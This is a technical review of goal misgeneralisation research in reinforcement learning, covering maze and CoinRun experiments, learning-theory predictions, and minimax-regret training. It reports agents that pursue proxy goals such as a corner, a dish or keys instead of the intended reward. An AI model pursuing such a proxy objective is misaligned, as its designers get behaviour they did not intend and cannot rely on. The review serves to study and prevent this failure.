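To produce each estimate, a sampling procedure makes thousands of small random changes to the trained network's parameters, while a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting values. The estimate is the average rise in regret multiplied by 1,000. The changes raised regret by about 0.03 in the first stage, 0.13 in the second and 0.33 in the third. The estimates may have risen across the stages only because a policy with low regret has more room to get worse. Using the 23 runs that passed through all three stages, Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the estimates were a linear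 function of regret (p ≈ 0.0001). The estimates also fell gradually during the third stage, when regret barely changed. These checks rule out a linear relation, but regret could still account for part of the rise.

In another check, the researchers estimated complexity using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The policies of the second and third stages both have zero regret in those levels, so performance there cannot distinguish them. The transition between the two stages still often appeared as a spike in the estimate or a change in its slope. However, the estimates varied much more than before, within and between runs, so this is not yet a reliable way to detect a change of goal without distinguishing levels.

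Some agents skipped the corner-seeking stage. This happened in some runs with α at 0.7 and γ at 0.98, and in all runs with γ at 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7. The free energy formula can explain this. Corner-seeking, the second stage, can appear only if it overtakes the first stage before the third does. A larger α makes corner-seeking perform worse compared with going to the cheese. A γ closer to 1 reduces the penalty for delay, so the agent gains less by replacing its random mixture of up and left moves with a direct route to the corner.

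The timing of the transitions fits the theory less well. For the move from the first stage to the second, Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of updates as

−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ),

with an error of at most 9.1%. The last term is what we would expect, since cheaper delays mean a smaller gain in regret and a later transition. But the fitted time also rises with α, from about 850 updates at 0.4 to 1,060 at 0.7 when γ is 0.98. Elliott and colleagues note that a larger α gives the agent more reason to leave the first stage, so with δλ fixed the transition should have come earlier. This fit covers only the move to corner-seeking and not the later move to the intended goal.

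The theory's absolute numbers are also too low if we simply count episodes. A mouse in the second stage never moves right or down, so it misses randomly placed cheese about 71% of the time. With γ at 0.98, this gives an L of about 0.62. With an α of 0.6 and the measured complexity gap, the formula then gives a critical sample size of about 4,600 episodes, less than half of a single batch. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, the agent was still heading for the corner after about 2,000 updates, or 19 million episodes. The sample sizes in the earlier table therefore don't predict how long real training takes. At best, they show how the requirement changes with α.

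### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

One reason for such a large discrepancy is that the formula compares the posterior weight of different regions of parameter space, but doesn't account for how long training takes to reach them. Agents learn by stochastic gradient descent, which changes the parameters a little at a time using noisy gradient estimates from small batches, so it cannot jump to a distant region just because that region has more posterior weight. According to *Math for AI safety*, the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to gradient descent.

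*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which stochastic gradient descent behaves like sampling from a "tempered" posterior, in which a constant factor scales the weight given to the data. The steps must be small, the batches must be small random samples from a fixed data set, and the gradient noise must vary slowly across parameter space. The factor depends on the step size and the batch size, so one episode need not count as one unit of n. A small enough factor would greatly increase the critical sample size. Reinforcement learning does not meet the fixed-data condition, because the agent's behaviour determines what it experiences.

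According to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), there is little reason in theory to expect gradient descent to prefer the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers, although experimental evidence that it does is growing. Elliott and colleagues also describe the exact relationship between the two as an open problem, and they use the Bayesian theory as a source of predictions to test.

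The theorem requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting position. This condition holds in the cheese maze, where moves are deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails in a game of chance, where a lucky player can beat the best expected score.

A further condition limits how much the regret estimates may vary near a solution. The first condition implies this one wherever regret is as low as possible, including at the intended policy. It has to be checked separately for a proxy policy, because the proxy has positive regret whenever α and L are above zero. The proxy must also be a local minimum, meaning that no small change to the parameters would reduce its regret. Otherwise, gradient descent may leave the proxy regardless of the tradeoff between regret and complexity.

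The theorem also requires the policy to depend on the parameters through analytic (very smooth) functions. The network in the experiment uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. The approximation leaves out terms that matter when n is small, including most of the influence of the prior. Elliott and colleagues point out that a different prior could delay or remove a transition.

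The largest gap in the evidence is that Elliott and colleagues tested no share α between zero and 40%, while goal misgeneralisation is mainly a concern at shares of a few per cent or less. A direct test would be to train the same network at several small shares and record how many distinguishing levels it had trained on when it stopped heading for the corner. If that number stayed nearly constant as α fell, as in the table above, longer training could make up for a small share. If it rose steeply, the share itself would matter in a way that the Bayesian account leaves out.

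## Experiments that varied the share of distinguishing levels

Researchers have tested small shares of distinguishing levels in a platform game and three maze tasks. The share that was enough for agents to learn the intended goal ranged from about 1% to 10%. In the one task where researchers extended training, this share fell as training went on.

### CoinRun

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points (10), and reaching it ends the episode. It normally lies at the far right, next to the end wall, so an agent that just heads right does as well as one that looks for the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The layouts varied a great deal, and the agents learned to handle new ones, but no training layout separated the coin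 from the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues were the first to measure how distinguishing levels affect the goal an agent learns, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (May 2021). They trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels, then tested them in levels where the coin was always placed randomly. The 2022 version of the paper extends the range to 20%.

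The researchers counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralisation when it missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, goal misgeneralisation was about a third as frequent as when it was never placed randomly. Larger shares reduced it further.

In the 2021 results, capability failures became more frequent as the share of distinguishing levels rose. This slightly complicates the comparison, because an agent that dies halfway can't run past the coin to the end wall, so some of the drop in goal misgeneralisation could reflect more deaths. In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures separately, in the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end.

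Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it while moving right. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed it slightly less often than this, so they may not have ignored it completely.

An agent that follows the proxy goal also loses less reward because it sometimes reaches the coin by accident. If 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin and the agent hits half of those coins while heading right, it loses only 1% of its average reward. The actual loss depends on the layouts, but it can't be more than 2%. Even this small loss was enough to change what most of the agents did.

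Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that runs to the end of a level might be heading for the tall wall there instead of simply moving right. Their other tests favoured "move right", but the random coins worked against both proxies, because a coin in the middle of a level distinguishes the intended goal from either one.

Neither version of the experiment tested a share between 0% and 2%, so 2% is an upper limit on the share needed for a large improvement in this game. A much smaller share might have worked nearly as well.

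### Widening the range of goal positions

In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues increased the size of the region that could hold the cheese from 1 (always in the corner) to 16. If we ignore the walls, the cheese is outside the exact corner in 75% of levels at size 2, 94% at size 4 and 99.6% at size 16.

As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, though only large regions stopped them from relying on location. Beyond size 4, nearly all levels already had the cheese outside the corner, so the later improvement must have come mainly from the wider spread of cheese positions.

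Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment in 2022 and found that a much narrower spread of coin positions was enough. They varied the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length. In one version of the training levels, the coin was equally likely to be 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along. Agents trained on these levels learned to collect coins anywhere in the level, including far to the left of any coin they had seen in training.

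The 20% in this result refers to a stretch of the level, not a share of the training data. About two-thirds of the training levels had the coin before the end of the level, so the nominal share of distinguishing levels was far above the 2% that Langosco and colleagues had tested. Like the maze experiment, this one shows how widely the goal's position has to vary when distinguishing levels are already common, but not how rare those levels can be.

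The two results may differ because of the layout of the tasks. An agent crossing a CoinRun level from left to right passes every horizontal position, so if it learns to pick up coins near the end, the same habit can work earlier in the level. A mouse that learns to go to the upper right and look for cheese there may never come near cheese at the lower left. Neither group tested this explanation, and the learners differed too. Shah and colleagues used a network with a memory, a different training method, and almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000.

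They averaged their results over ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds, and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. From each run, they kept the version with the highest average reward during training, which may give a better result than keeping the last one. They also took the agents trained with the coin always at the end and tested them in levels where the coin was invisible. These agents earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, which suggests that they only hit it by accident. This is a slightly stronger failure than Langosco and colleagues found.

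### Three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares from 10% down to 0.001% in three maze tasks.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ambiguous levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish in separate random places |
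| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

In the dish task, touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish can't go on to find the cheese. In the keys task, each chest uses up one key, so the mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level. Collecting every key makes sense as a way to open chests when keys are scarce, but most of the keys are useless when there are ten keys and three chests.

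The agents used a convolutional network (a type designed for images and grids) with no memory, similar to the one Langosco and colleagues had used. Both groups trained with proximal policy optimisation, a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy. But the mazes were simpler to read than CoinRun's screen images, because the agent received a grid of yes-or-no values for each kind of object.

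Training used domain randomisation and lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese tasks and 400 million in the keys task. The researchers then tested each agent for 512 steps in each of 256 distinguishing levels, long enough for at least four attempts per level. They averaged the results over several seeds (eight in the corner task).

The agents misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. The dish result comes from a version of the task in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish six times in the observation and the cheese only once, to encourage the agent to follow the dish. Methods that select levels according to the agent's regret generally did better with the same share of distinguishing levels.

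The agents trained only on distinguishing levels provide a realistic ceiling for these results, since even a perfect mouse would earn nothing in the test mazes where walls block the way to the cheese. The agents trained with no distinguishing levels provide the floor, which is above zero because a mouse on its way to the corner will sometimes come across the cheese. The invisible-coin baseline serves the same purpose in CoinRun.

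When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, agents trained with a larger share of distinguishing levels found it in more positions, so the change between floor and ceiling was not a clean switch from one goal to the other. An average over seeds can also hide differences between runs. If the average return is half the maximum, all eight agents might be finding the cheese half the time, or four might always find it and four never.

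### Checking for incompetence

A low return in distinguishing levels doesn't prove that an agent is following the proxy goal. A mouse that has rarely seen cheese outside the corner might get confused by it and wander around. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also measured how the same agents did in ambiguous levels, and how much reward they would have earned in distinguishing levels if the proxy goal had been the one rewarded.

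In ambiguous levels, the agents in both cheese tasks earned high returns regardless of the share of distinguishing levels in training. The agents in the keys task did too, except that those trained only on distinguishing levels did badly when keys were scarce, a situation they had not encountered in training.

This test shows that the failing mice could find their way through a maze, but they might still have lost that skill when the cheese was somewhere unusual. To check this, the researchers measured a proxy return in distinguishing levels, which they never used in training. Each mouse got a hypothetical point the first time it reached the corner or, in the dish task, for reaching the dish. At the shares where the agents found less cheese, they reached the corner or the dish more often, whereas mice that could no longer navigate would have done badly on both measures.

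Even a perfect corner-seeking mouse would average well under one point per maze on this test. In the distinguishing mazes, the corner is a wall a quarter of the time, and when it is open, other walls block the mouse's path about 18% of the time. The mouse can therefore reach the corner in only about six mazes out of ten, so a proxy return of around 0.6 would mean that it went there almost every time it could.

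The evidence is weaker in the keys task, where it is hard to write down an exact proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so a mouse that carries more than three keys has probably put too much effort into collecting them. But some of the extra keys may have been on its route, so that picking them up took no extra steps.

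### Longer training

The 1% figure for the dish task applies to agents trained for 200 million steps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also ran longer training of up to 1,500 million steps on this task, where domain randomisation had done best, using three seeds and testing the agents every 100 million steps.

Training for up to seven and a half times as long reduced the share of distinguishing levels needed from about 1% to 0.1%, where the agents gradually recovered. At smaller shares, agents trained for 1,500 million steps still did worse than most agents trained for 200 million steps with regret-based level selection.

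Even longer training might work at these smaller shares. At a share of 0.01%, an agent would need 20 billion steps to meet as many distinguishing levels as the successful 1% agents met in 200 million. A run of 200 million steps took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 20 billion would take a little under three days. If the agent still followed the dish after that, it would be good evidence that the share itself matters, and not only the number of distinguishing levels the agent meets.

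Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not extend training in the corner and keys tasks. The 10% figures there might also fall with more training, but we can't estimate by how much from the dish result.

### Comparing 1%, 2% and 10%

The three figures come from different kinds of measurement, as the table shows.

| Task | Share that was enough | Smaller share that was not | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
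| CoinRun | 2%, for a large improvement | 0% | 200 million |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | 0.1% | 200 million |
| Cheese on a dish, longer training | 0.1% | 0.01% | Up to 1,500 million |
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | 1% | 200 million |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | 1% | 400 million |

Each figure gives only a range for the share needed. The range is 0.1% to 1% in the dish task with standard training, 1% to 10% in the corner task, and 0% to 2% in CoinRun. The share needed in CoinRun could therefore be higher or lower than in the dish task, and the tenfold difference between the dish and corner tasks could really be much smaller or much larger. The results do establish that, with the same training method and number of steps, a share of 1% was enough in the dish task but not in the corner task.

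The groups also judged success differently. Langosco and colleagues reported a great improvement in CoinRun at 2% and further gains at higher shares, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues overstate the result when they describe 2% as preventing goal misgeneralisation. The thresholds in the maze tasks are based on where the average return starts to drop, with no fixed standard for success. A designer who can accept one failure in ten would need a smaller share than one who can accept only one in a thousand.

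Training also differed in ways that could affect the share needed. The CoinRun agents trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels, so they could see the same level many times, while the maze agents got new levels in every batch. If the coin's position was fixed for each level, 2% of the CoinRun set is only 2,000 distinguishing levels. The CoinRun agents' learning rate was also ten times the maze agents', and their bonus for random behaviour was ten times the one used in the cheese tasks. A more random agent is more likely to reach a misplaced coin by chance and be rewarded for it, which might reduce the share needed. None of these experiments varied the bonus or the learning rate on its own, so the size of their effects is unknown.

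The dish task gives the strongest reason not to treat any of these figures as a constant. The share of distinguishing levels needed fell about tenfold when training continued, even though the task, the network and the training method stayed the same.

These tasks are also not a random sample of what agents might learn. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their own examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so those examples are little evidence of how likely it is in practice. The maze tasks have the same limitation, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues picked a proxy in advance and built the ambiguous levels around it. In an ordinary task, an agent might be less likely to learn the proxy, and a smaller share of distinguishing levels would then be enough. An ordinary task might also have proxies that nobody has thought of and that no training level distinguishes from the intended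 goal.

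## Why the share needed differs between tasks

A share of 1% was enough in the dish task but not in the corner task. The share an agent needs can depend on how often it finds the intended reward by chance, how easily its network learns the features of each goal, how much the distinguishing levels vary, and what it has learned before training on them. Researchers have mostly studied these factors separately, and some of the evidence comes from agents that never trained on a distinguishing level.

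### How often the agent finds the reward by chance

The maze agents learn by policy gradients, which means that each update moves the network's parameters in the direction that seems to raise average return fastest. The average return is a weighted sum over the two kinds of level, so its gradient is too:

∇V(π; train) = α ∇V(π; D) + (1 − α) ∇V(π; A),

where D is the distribution of distinguishing levels and A that of ambiguous ones. A small α shrinks the contribution of the distinguishing levels in direct proportion. But that contribution also depends on what the agent currently does, because it learns only from its own episodes.

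Suppose that α, the share of distinguishing levels, is 1% and that a corner-seeking mouse finds the cheese in 5% of those levels. With one attempt per level, a batch of 256 levels contains 2.56 distinguishing levels on average, so the mouse gets a reward away from the corner about once every eight batches. In eight batches it also collects cheese in the corner about 1,600 times, allowing for mazes where walls block the way. A run of 200 million steps would include about 780 rewards away from the corner, or 78 if α were 0.1%.

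A simple model shows how much this slows learning. Let p be the probability that the mouse goes to the cheese in a distinguishing level, where it earns 1 for the cheese and nothing for the corner. Let a single parameter u control this probability, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The average return in these levels is p, which changes with u at the rate p(1 − p), so the distinguishing levels contribute

α p (1 − p)

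to the gradient. The factor 1 − p is the mouse's average regret in distinguishing levels, which the threshold model called L. The gradient is therefore αL, the regret that the mouse incurs in training, multiplied by p. In the threshold model only αL matters, so a mouse that never finds the cheese has the most to gain from changing its behaviour. In policy-gradient training, that mouse has nothing to learn from.

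The gradient is largest when p is 50%, and at 5% it is about a fifth of that. The table shows the share a mouse would need to reach a p of 50% as quickly as one that starts at 5% with an α of 1%, if both follow this gradient in small steps.

| Chance of finding the cheese at the start | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26% |
| 5% | 1% |
| 1% | 4.4% |

The model leaves out the ambiguous levels, where every success strengthens the agent's tendency to go to the corner and may lower p further. Proximal policy optimisation compares each return with a prediction, which in principle makes the gradient estimates less noisy without changing their average.

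Not every accidental find teaches the mouse to seek the cheese. If the cheese lies on the mouse's usual route, the reward strengthens that route. Only finds that follow a random detour teach the mouse to leave it. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) measured how common accidental finds are in a five-by-five maze without dead ends. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object, always by accident, about 20% of the time. If a mouse finds the cheese in 5% of distinguishing levels, the reward may therefore reinforce seeking it much less than the model suggests.

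An agent that rarely finds the cheese keeps producing episodes without cheese, so episodes with cheese stay scarce. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) studied how an agent's behavior affects the data it gets. They found conditions under which learning passes through a series of plateaus and the agent learns one thing at a time, even when learning several in parallel would be better. The long corner-seeking plateaus in the open maze look similar.

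The share needed may differ between tasks partly because agents can find the reward by chance more easily in some tasks than in others. In CoinRun, a misplaced coin is never far from the agent's route, so a small random jump can be enough to reach it. This would help explain why a 2% share had such a large effect there. In the keys task, Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that chests are much rarer in distinguishing levels than in ambiguous ones, so an agent is unlikely to earn a high return in distinguishing levels by chance. This fits the higher share of about 10% that the task needed. But none of the experiments measured how often agents found the reward through a detour, so this is only a plausible explanation.

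### Which features the network learns first

Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents adopt to be easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy might be easier because it depends on features that the network learns more readily, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent makes progress towards it more often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the effect of features in the dish task by varying how many channels of the agent's observation (grids that mark an object's position) showed the dish. The main experiments used six channels for the dish and one for the cheese. With one channel for each, domain randomisation was fairly robust to goal misgeneralisation even at small shares of disambiguating data. Extra dish channels made the agents much more likely to misgeneralise. The mazes and the reward stayed the same, so the 1% figure for this task depends partly on how the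 researchers encoded the dish.

A one-layer network shows why extra copies might matter. Suppose the cheese is on the dish, and each of the seven channels, six for the dish and one for the cheese, has its own weight, starting from zero. Every update then changes all seven weights by the same amount, so the dish weights supply six-sevenths of the network's response to that square and the cheese weight supplies one-seventh. When the cheese and the dish are apart, the dish attracts the mouse six times as strongly as the cheese does. With one channel each, the two would be equally attractive, and a few distinguishing levels could be enough to make the mouse prefer the cheese. The real network has many layers and random starting weights, so the ratio would not be exactly six to one.

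Features could also explain why the corner task needed a larger share than the dish task, despite the dish's extra channels. In ambiguous dish levels, the cheese and the dish move around together, so the mouse has to look for a marked square, and part of what it learns concerns the cheese. In ambiguous corner levels, the cheese never moves, so the mouse can ignore the cheese channel. When the cheese appears elsewhere, the mouse has to learn to look for it from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

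It is hard to predict which features a network will favour. In the test by Langosco and colleagues, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This apparent preference for colour over shape arose partly because the agent could see the gem more often. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the game's image for the agent made lines disappear about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time.

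Researchers built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed between agents. Most of these agents still strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, though several had no preference. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line to the gem.

The likely reason is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel can detect a yellow gem but not a green line. One that relies on the green channel can detect the yellow gem and the green line but not a red line. In mazes with a black background, an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted for 56%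 of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from which channel the agent happened to rely on, which could change with the seed.

None of these agents trained on levels that distinguished colour from shape, yet some seeds produced agents that already follow lines fairly well and others produced agents that follow a colour. If the intended goal is "reach the line", the number of distinguishing levels needed to correct the agent could therefore vary between runs that use the same data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still navigated well. An experiment with eight seeds would almost certainly miss such an agent.

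Shape usually mattered more than colour in the mazes of Brown and Young. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Each object in these mazes filled 16 by 16 pixels, whereas the agents tested by Langosco and colleagues saw mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares in an image only 64 pixels wide. The two groups also used different networks. These differences could explain the opposite results, and neither result is a general rule about colour and shape.

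### How varied the distinguishing levels are

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues confined the cheese in distinguishing levels to a block of c by c squares around the corner, domain randomisation failed at every block size. The distinguishing levels were probably too rare for extra variety to help, since returns should have risen as the block grew if a lack of variety had been the only problem. Some agents trained with regret-based level selection learned to find cheese elsewhere in the maze, although their training also started from confined cheese positions. A narrow range of positions can therefore be enough for some learners, provided they train on distinguishing levels often.

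A small block also weakens the learning signal. With a two-by-two block, the cheese is still in the corner in a quarter of the levels meant to distinguish the two goals. In an open maze, a mouse that starts outside the block must pass through one of the two squares next to the corner to reach the corner. If the cheese is on one of those squares, the mouse will find it by accident about half the time. The mouse therefore loses little by ignoring the cheese, and the rewards it gets mostly strengthen its usual route.

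Variety had a clearer effect in the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Widening the region where the cheese could appear kept helping even after nearly all training levels were distinguishing, so variety seems to help once distinguishing levels are common enough for the agent to learn from them.

Variety helps partly because it favours rules that work everywhere. Suppose a mouse learns to check the square to the right of the corner. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any of the 168 other squares, this rule succeeds in about one distinguishing level in 168, while "go to the cheese" succeeds in all of them. If the cheese were confined to a two-by-two block that includes the corner, the first rule would succeed in one level in three. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model with a similar trade-off, in which the general strategy is to reason about what will earn reward. When this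 strategy starts out less likely, more diverse training can compensate, so that the strategy still dominates by the end.

### What the agent has already learned

The maze experiments mixed the distinguishing levels evenly into training, but a designer might discover a proxy late and add levels to correct it. Brown and Young studied how earlier training affects what an agent learns later. They used 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). They trained one agent to reach each object, then trained copies of these agents for a second stage with a red or black object as the goal. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, and the main analysis covered the 108 resulting agents.

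The researchers measured the agents' preferences by putting each agent in mazes with two objects and recording which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that no agent had trained on, and ran each agent 100 times on each pair.

Preferences from the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamonds than an agent trained only on the red cross. Existing preferences also limited how strongly agents learned new ones when the two goals shared a feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more but crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, even though the cross was generally the strongest feature.

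Brown and Young explain these results with a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, which training changes. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ · S w,

where the matrix S describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. The probability of pursuing the object when it is alone in the maze is p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on that object then changes w in the direction

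(1 − τv) p (1 − p) Sᵀφ.

As in the simple model of the mouse, the factor p(1 − p) makes learning slow when success is rare. Training raises the goal's value, v, only until it reaches 1/τ, where τ represents how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. It divides this increase among the goal's features.

The next table shows a simplified case in which all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at zero, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

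| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent that has trained on the red diamond gives red a value of 0.5, so the red cross is already halfway to its target value. When the agent then trains on the red cross, the features red and cross each gain half of the remaining 0.5, so cross ends at 0.25. If the agent trains on the red cross first, cross ends at 0.5. The order makes no difference if the goals have no feature in common. In the experiment, too, strong order effects appeared only when the goals shared a feature.

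With S fitted to the data, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 87.7% of pairs, excluding near ties. A version that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87.1% of pairs, and one that used only the last stage was correct in 77.3%. Earlier training therefore matters a good deal, but the order of the stages adds little on average. The study used one type of network, and only one seed for each training sequence, so some differences between agents could be due to chance.

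### Gradient starvation

Brown and Young compare the way existing preferences hold back new ones to gradient starvation in supervised learning. Once a network can get the right answer from one feature, its errors become small, and so do the updates that would have taught it other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term and proved a bound for a simple case. In that case, all examples of a class contain one feature, and a fraction f of them also contain a second. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class.

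Training stops when the network reaches a required confidence on every example of the class. If that confidence corresponds to odds of K to 1 for the right class, the odds when only the second feature is present are at most K^f to 1, where f is the share of examples that contain that feature. For a required confidence of 99%, K is 99. If a tenth of the examples contain the second feature, the odds from that feature alone are at most 99^0.1, or about 1.6 to 1, which is a confidence of 61%. If a hundredth contain it, the limit is 51%, hardly better than a guess. Raising the required confidence to 99.99% raises these limits only to 72% and 52%.

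The fraction f differs from α. Every training example that contains the second feature also contains the first, so training would not penalise a network for relying on the first feature alone. The bound describes how little a network may learn about a second feature from ambiguous data. This affects how likely the mouse is to go to the cheese when a distinguishing level comes up.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a network to tell photographs of cats and dogs apart after making the dogs brighter and the cats darker. It correctly classified every new photograph with the same changes, but only 43.2% of unaltered photographs, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to use brightness and had learned almost nothing about the animals.

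More training may not help if the data stays ambiguous. In a two-feature example in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small shift in the data let a network separate two classes using one feature, and the network then ignored the other feature. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not change this, but a penalty on large outputs did. *Gradient Starvation* also proves, for a simplified network with two coupled features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces how much the network learns about the weaker one. These results concern classification and do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where the agent's behaviour also affects its data.

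### Adding distinguishing levels late

Gradient starvation suggests that distinguishing levels could be less effective if they are added late. By then the mouse reliably goes to the corner, has learned little about the cheese and rarely finds it elsewhere, so the signal α p (1 − p) is weakest when the designer starts to rely on it. If the designer includes these levels from the start, the mouse could learn from them while it still moves randomly and sometimes comes across the cheese.

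But the persistence that Brown and Young found probably exaggerates the difficulty. The mazes in their main analysis contained one object each, so in the second stage an agent could never pursue the old goal at the expense of the new one, as it can in distinguishing levels. When the model includes a second, unrewarded object, training also lowers the value of that object's features. This correction is proportional to how often the agent already chooses the right object, so it too starts slowly if the agent nearly always follows the proxy.

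The experiment also changed the reward between stages, whereas a designer who adds distinguishing levels keeps the reward the same and changes the mix of levels. Brown and Young did not vary α, so their results don't show how many late levels would be enough. A direct test would give groups of agents the same number of distinguishing levels, spread evenly through training or concentrated at the beginning or the end.

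## Training more often on the levels the agent gets wrong

Domain randomisation keeps α, the share of distinguishing levels, fixed throughout training, but other methods let it change. A corner-seeking mouse has high regret in distinguishing levels and almost none in ambiguous ones, so a method that trains more often on high-regret levels automatically raises α, even if the designer doesn't know what the proxy goal is.

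### A game between the agent and an adversary

We can describe this kind of training as a game. The agent chooses a policy π, and an adversary, which is another part of the training program, chooses a distribution of levels Λ. The adversary scores the policy's average regret on those levels, and the agent scores the same number with a minus sign. The agent does best with a policy whose regret is as small as possible on the distribution that is worst for it:

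min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ].

This objective is called minimax expected regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues take it from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 work and apply it to goal misgeneralisation.

The adversary can choose the same level every time, so a policy has low regret in this game only if it has low regret on every level. If the mouse goes to the corner and stays there, the adversary can put the cheese somewhere else in every maze, and the mouse's regret is close to 1. If the mouse learns to fetch the cheese from every square but one, the adversary can always put the cheese in that square.

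### Theorem 2

Training will not find the exact minimum, so suppose again that it may produce any policy within a threshold ε, this time measured on worst-case regret:

max G(π; Λ) ≤ min [ max G(π′; Λ) ] + ε,

where each maximum is over level distributions and the minimum is over policies. Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues says that every such policy comes within ε of the best return at deployment:

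V(π; deploy) ≥ max V(π′; deploy) − ε.

The proof takes three steps. First, the minimum on the right of the threshold condition is zero. The agent can see which level it is in, so the policy π* that acts optimally in every level is available, and it has no regret on any distribution. The worst-case regret of π is therefore at most ε. Second, the deployment distribution is one of the distributions that the adversary could have chosen, so

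G(π; deploy) ≤ max G(π; Λ) ≤ ε.

Third, a policy's average regret equals the best average return minus the policy's average return, by the same identity used for the threshold model. Substituting this difference for G(π; deploy) gives the theorem.

This argument doesn't depend on the training distribution, so it doesn't depend on α either. In the threshold model, with 10% distinguishing levels in training and 90% at deployment, an ε of 0.02 allowed an average regret of up to 0.18 at deployment. Here the same ε allows at most 0.02. The limit also applies to each level separately, so a mouse can no longer ignore the cheese in a few squares and make up for it by doing well on other levels.

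Conversely, if a policy comes within ε of the best return on every possible distribution, its worst-case regret is at most ε, so it meets the threshold condition. Any method that protects against all shifts in the level distribution must therefore find such a policy, even if it doesn't explicitly minimise worst-case regret.

But an ε of 0.02 is much harder to reach on this objective than on average return, because the average version allows complete failure in 2% of levels and the minimax version allows it in none. The theorem replaces the difficulty of a small α with that of reaching a small ε, and it doesn't establish how much training that takes. It also limits only lost return, not which goal the agent learns. With γ at 0.999, a mouse that visits the corner before fetching the cheese may lose only 0.004, so it can still meet the condition.

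### What the theorem assumes

The adversary has to find the worst distribution of levels for whatever policy the agent has. If the regret on the distribution it picks is up to δ below the maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ, which matters little when δ is small. But if the adversary never finds a distinguishing level, a corner-seeking mouse has no regret on the levels the adversary picks, so δ is close to 1 and the guarantee allows almost any regret.

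The adversary must also be able to choose every level that matters at deployment, and the reward must be correct in the rare levels. The second condition is demanding because this method trains heavily on those levels.

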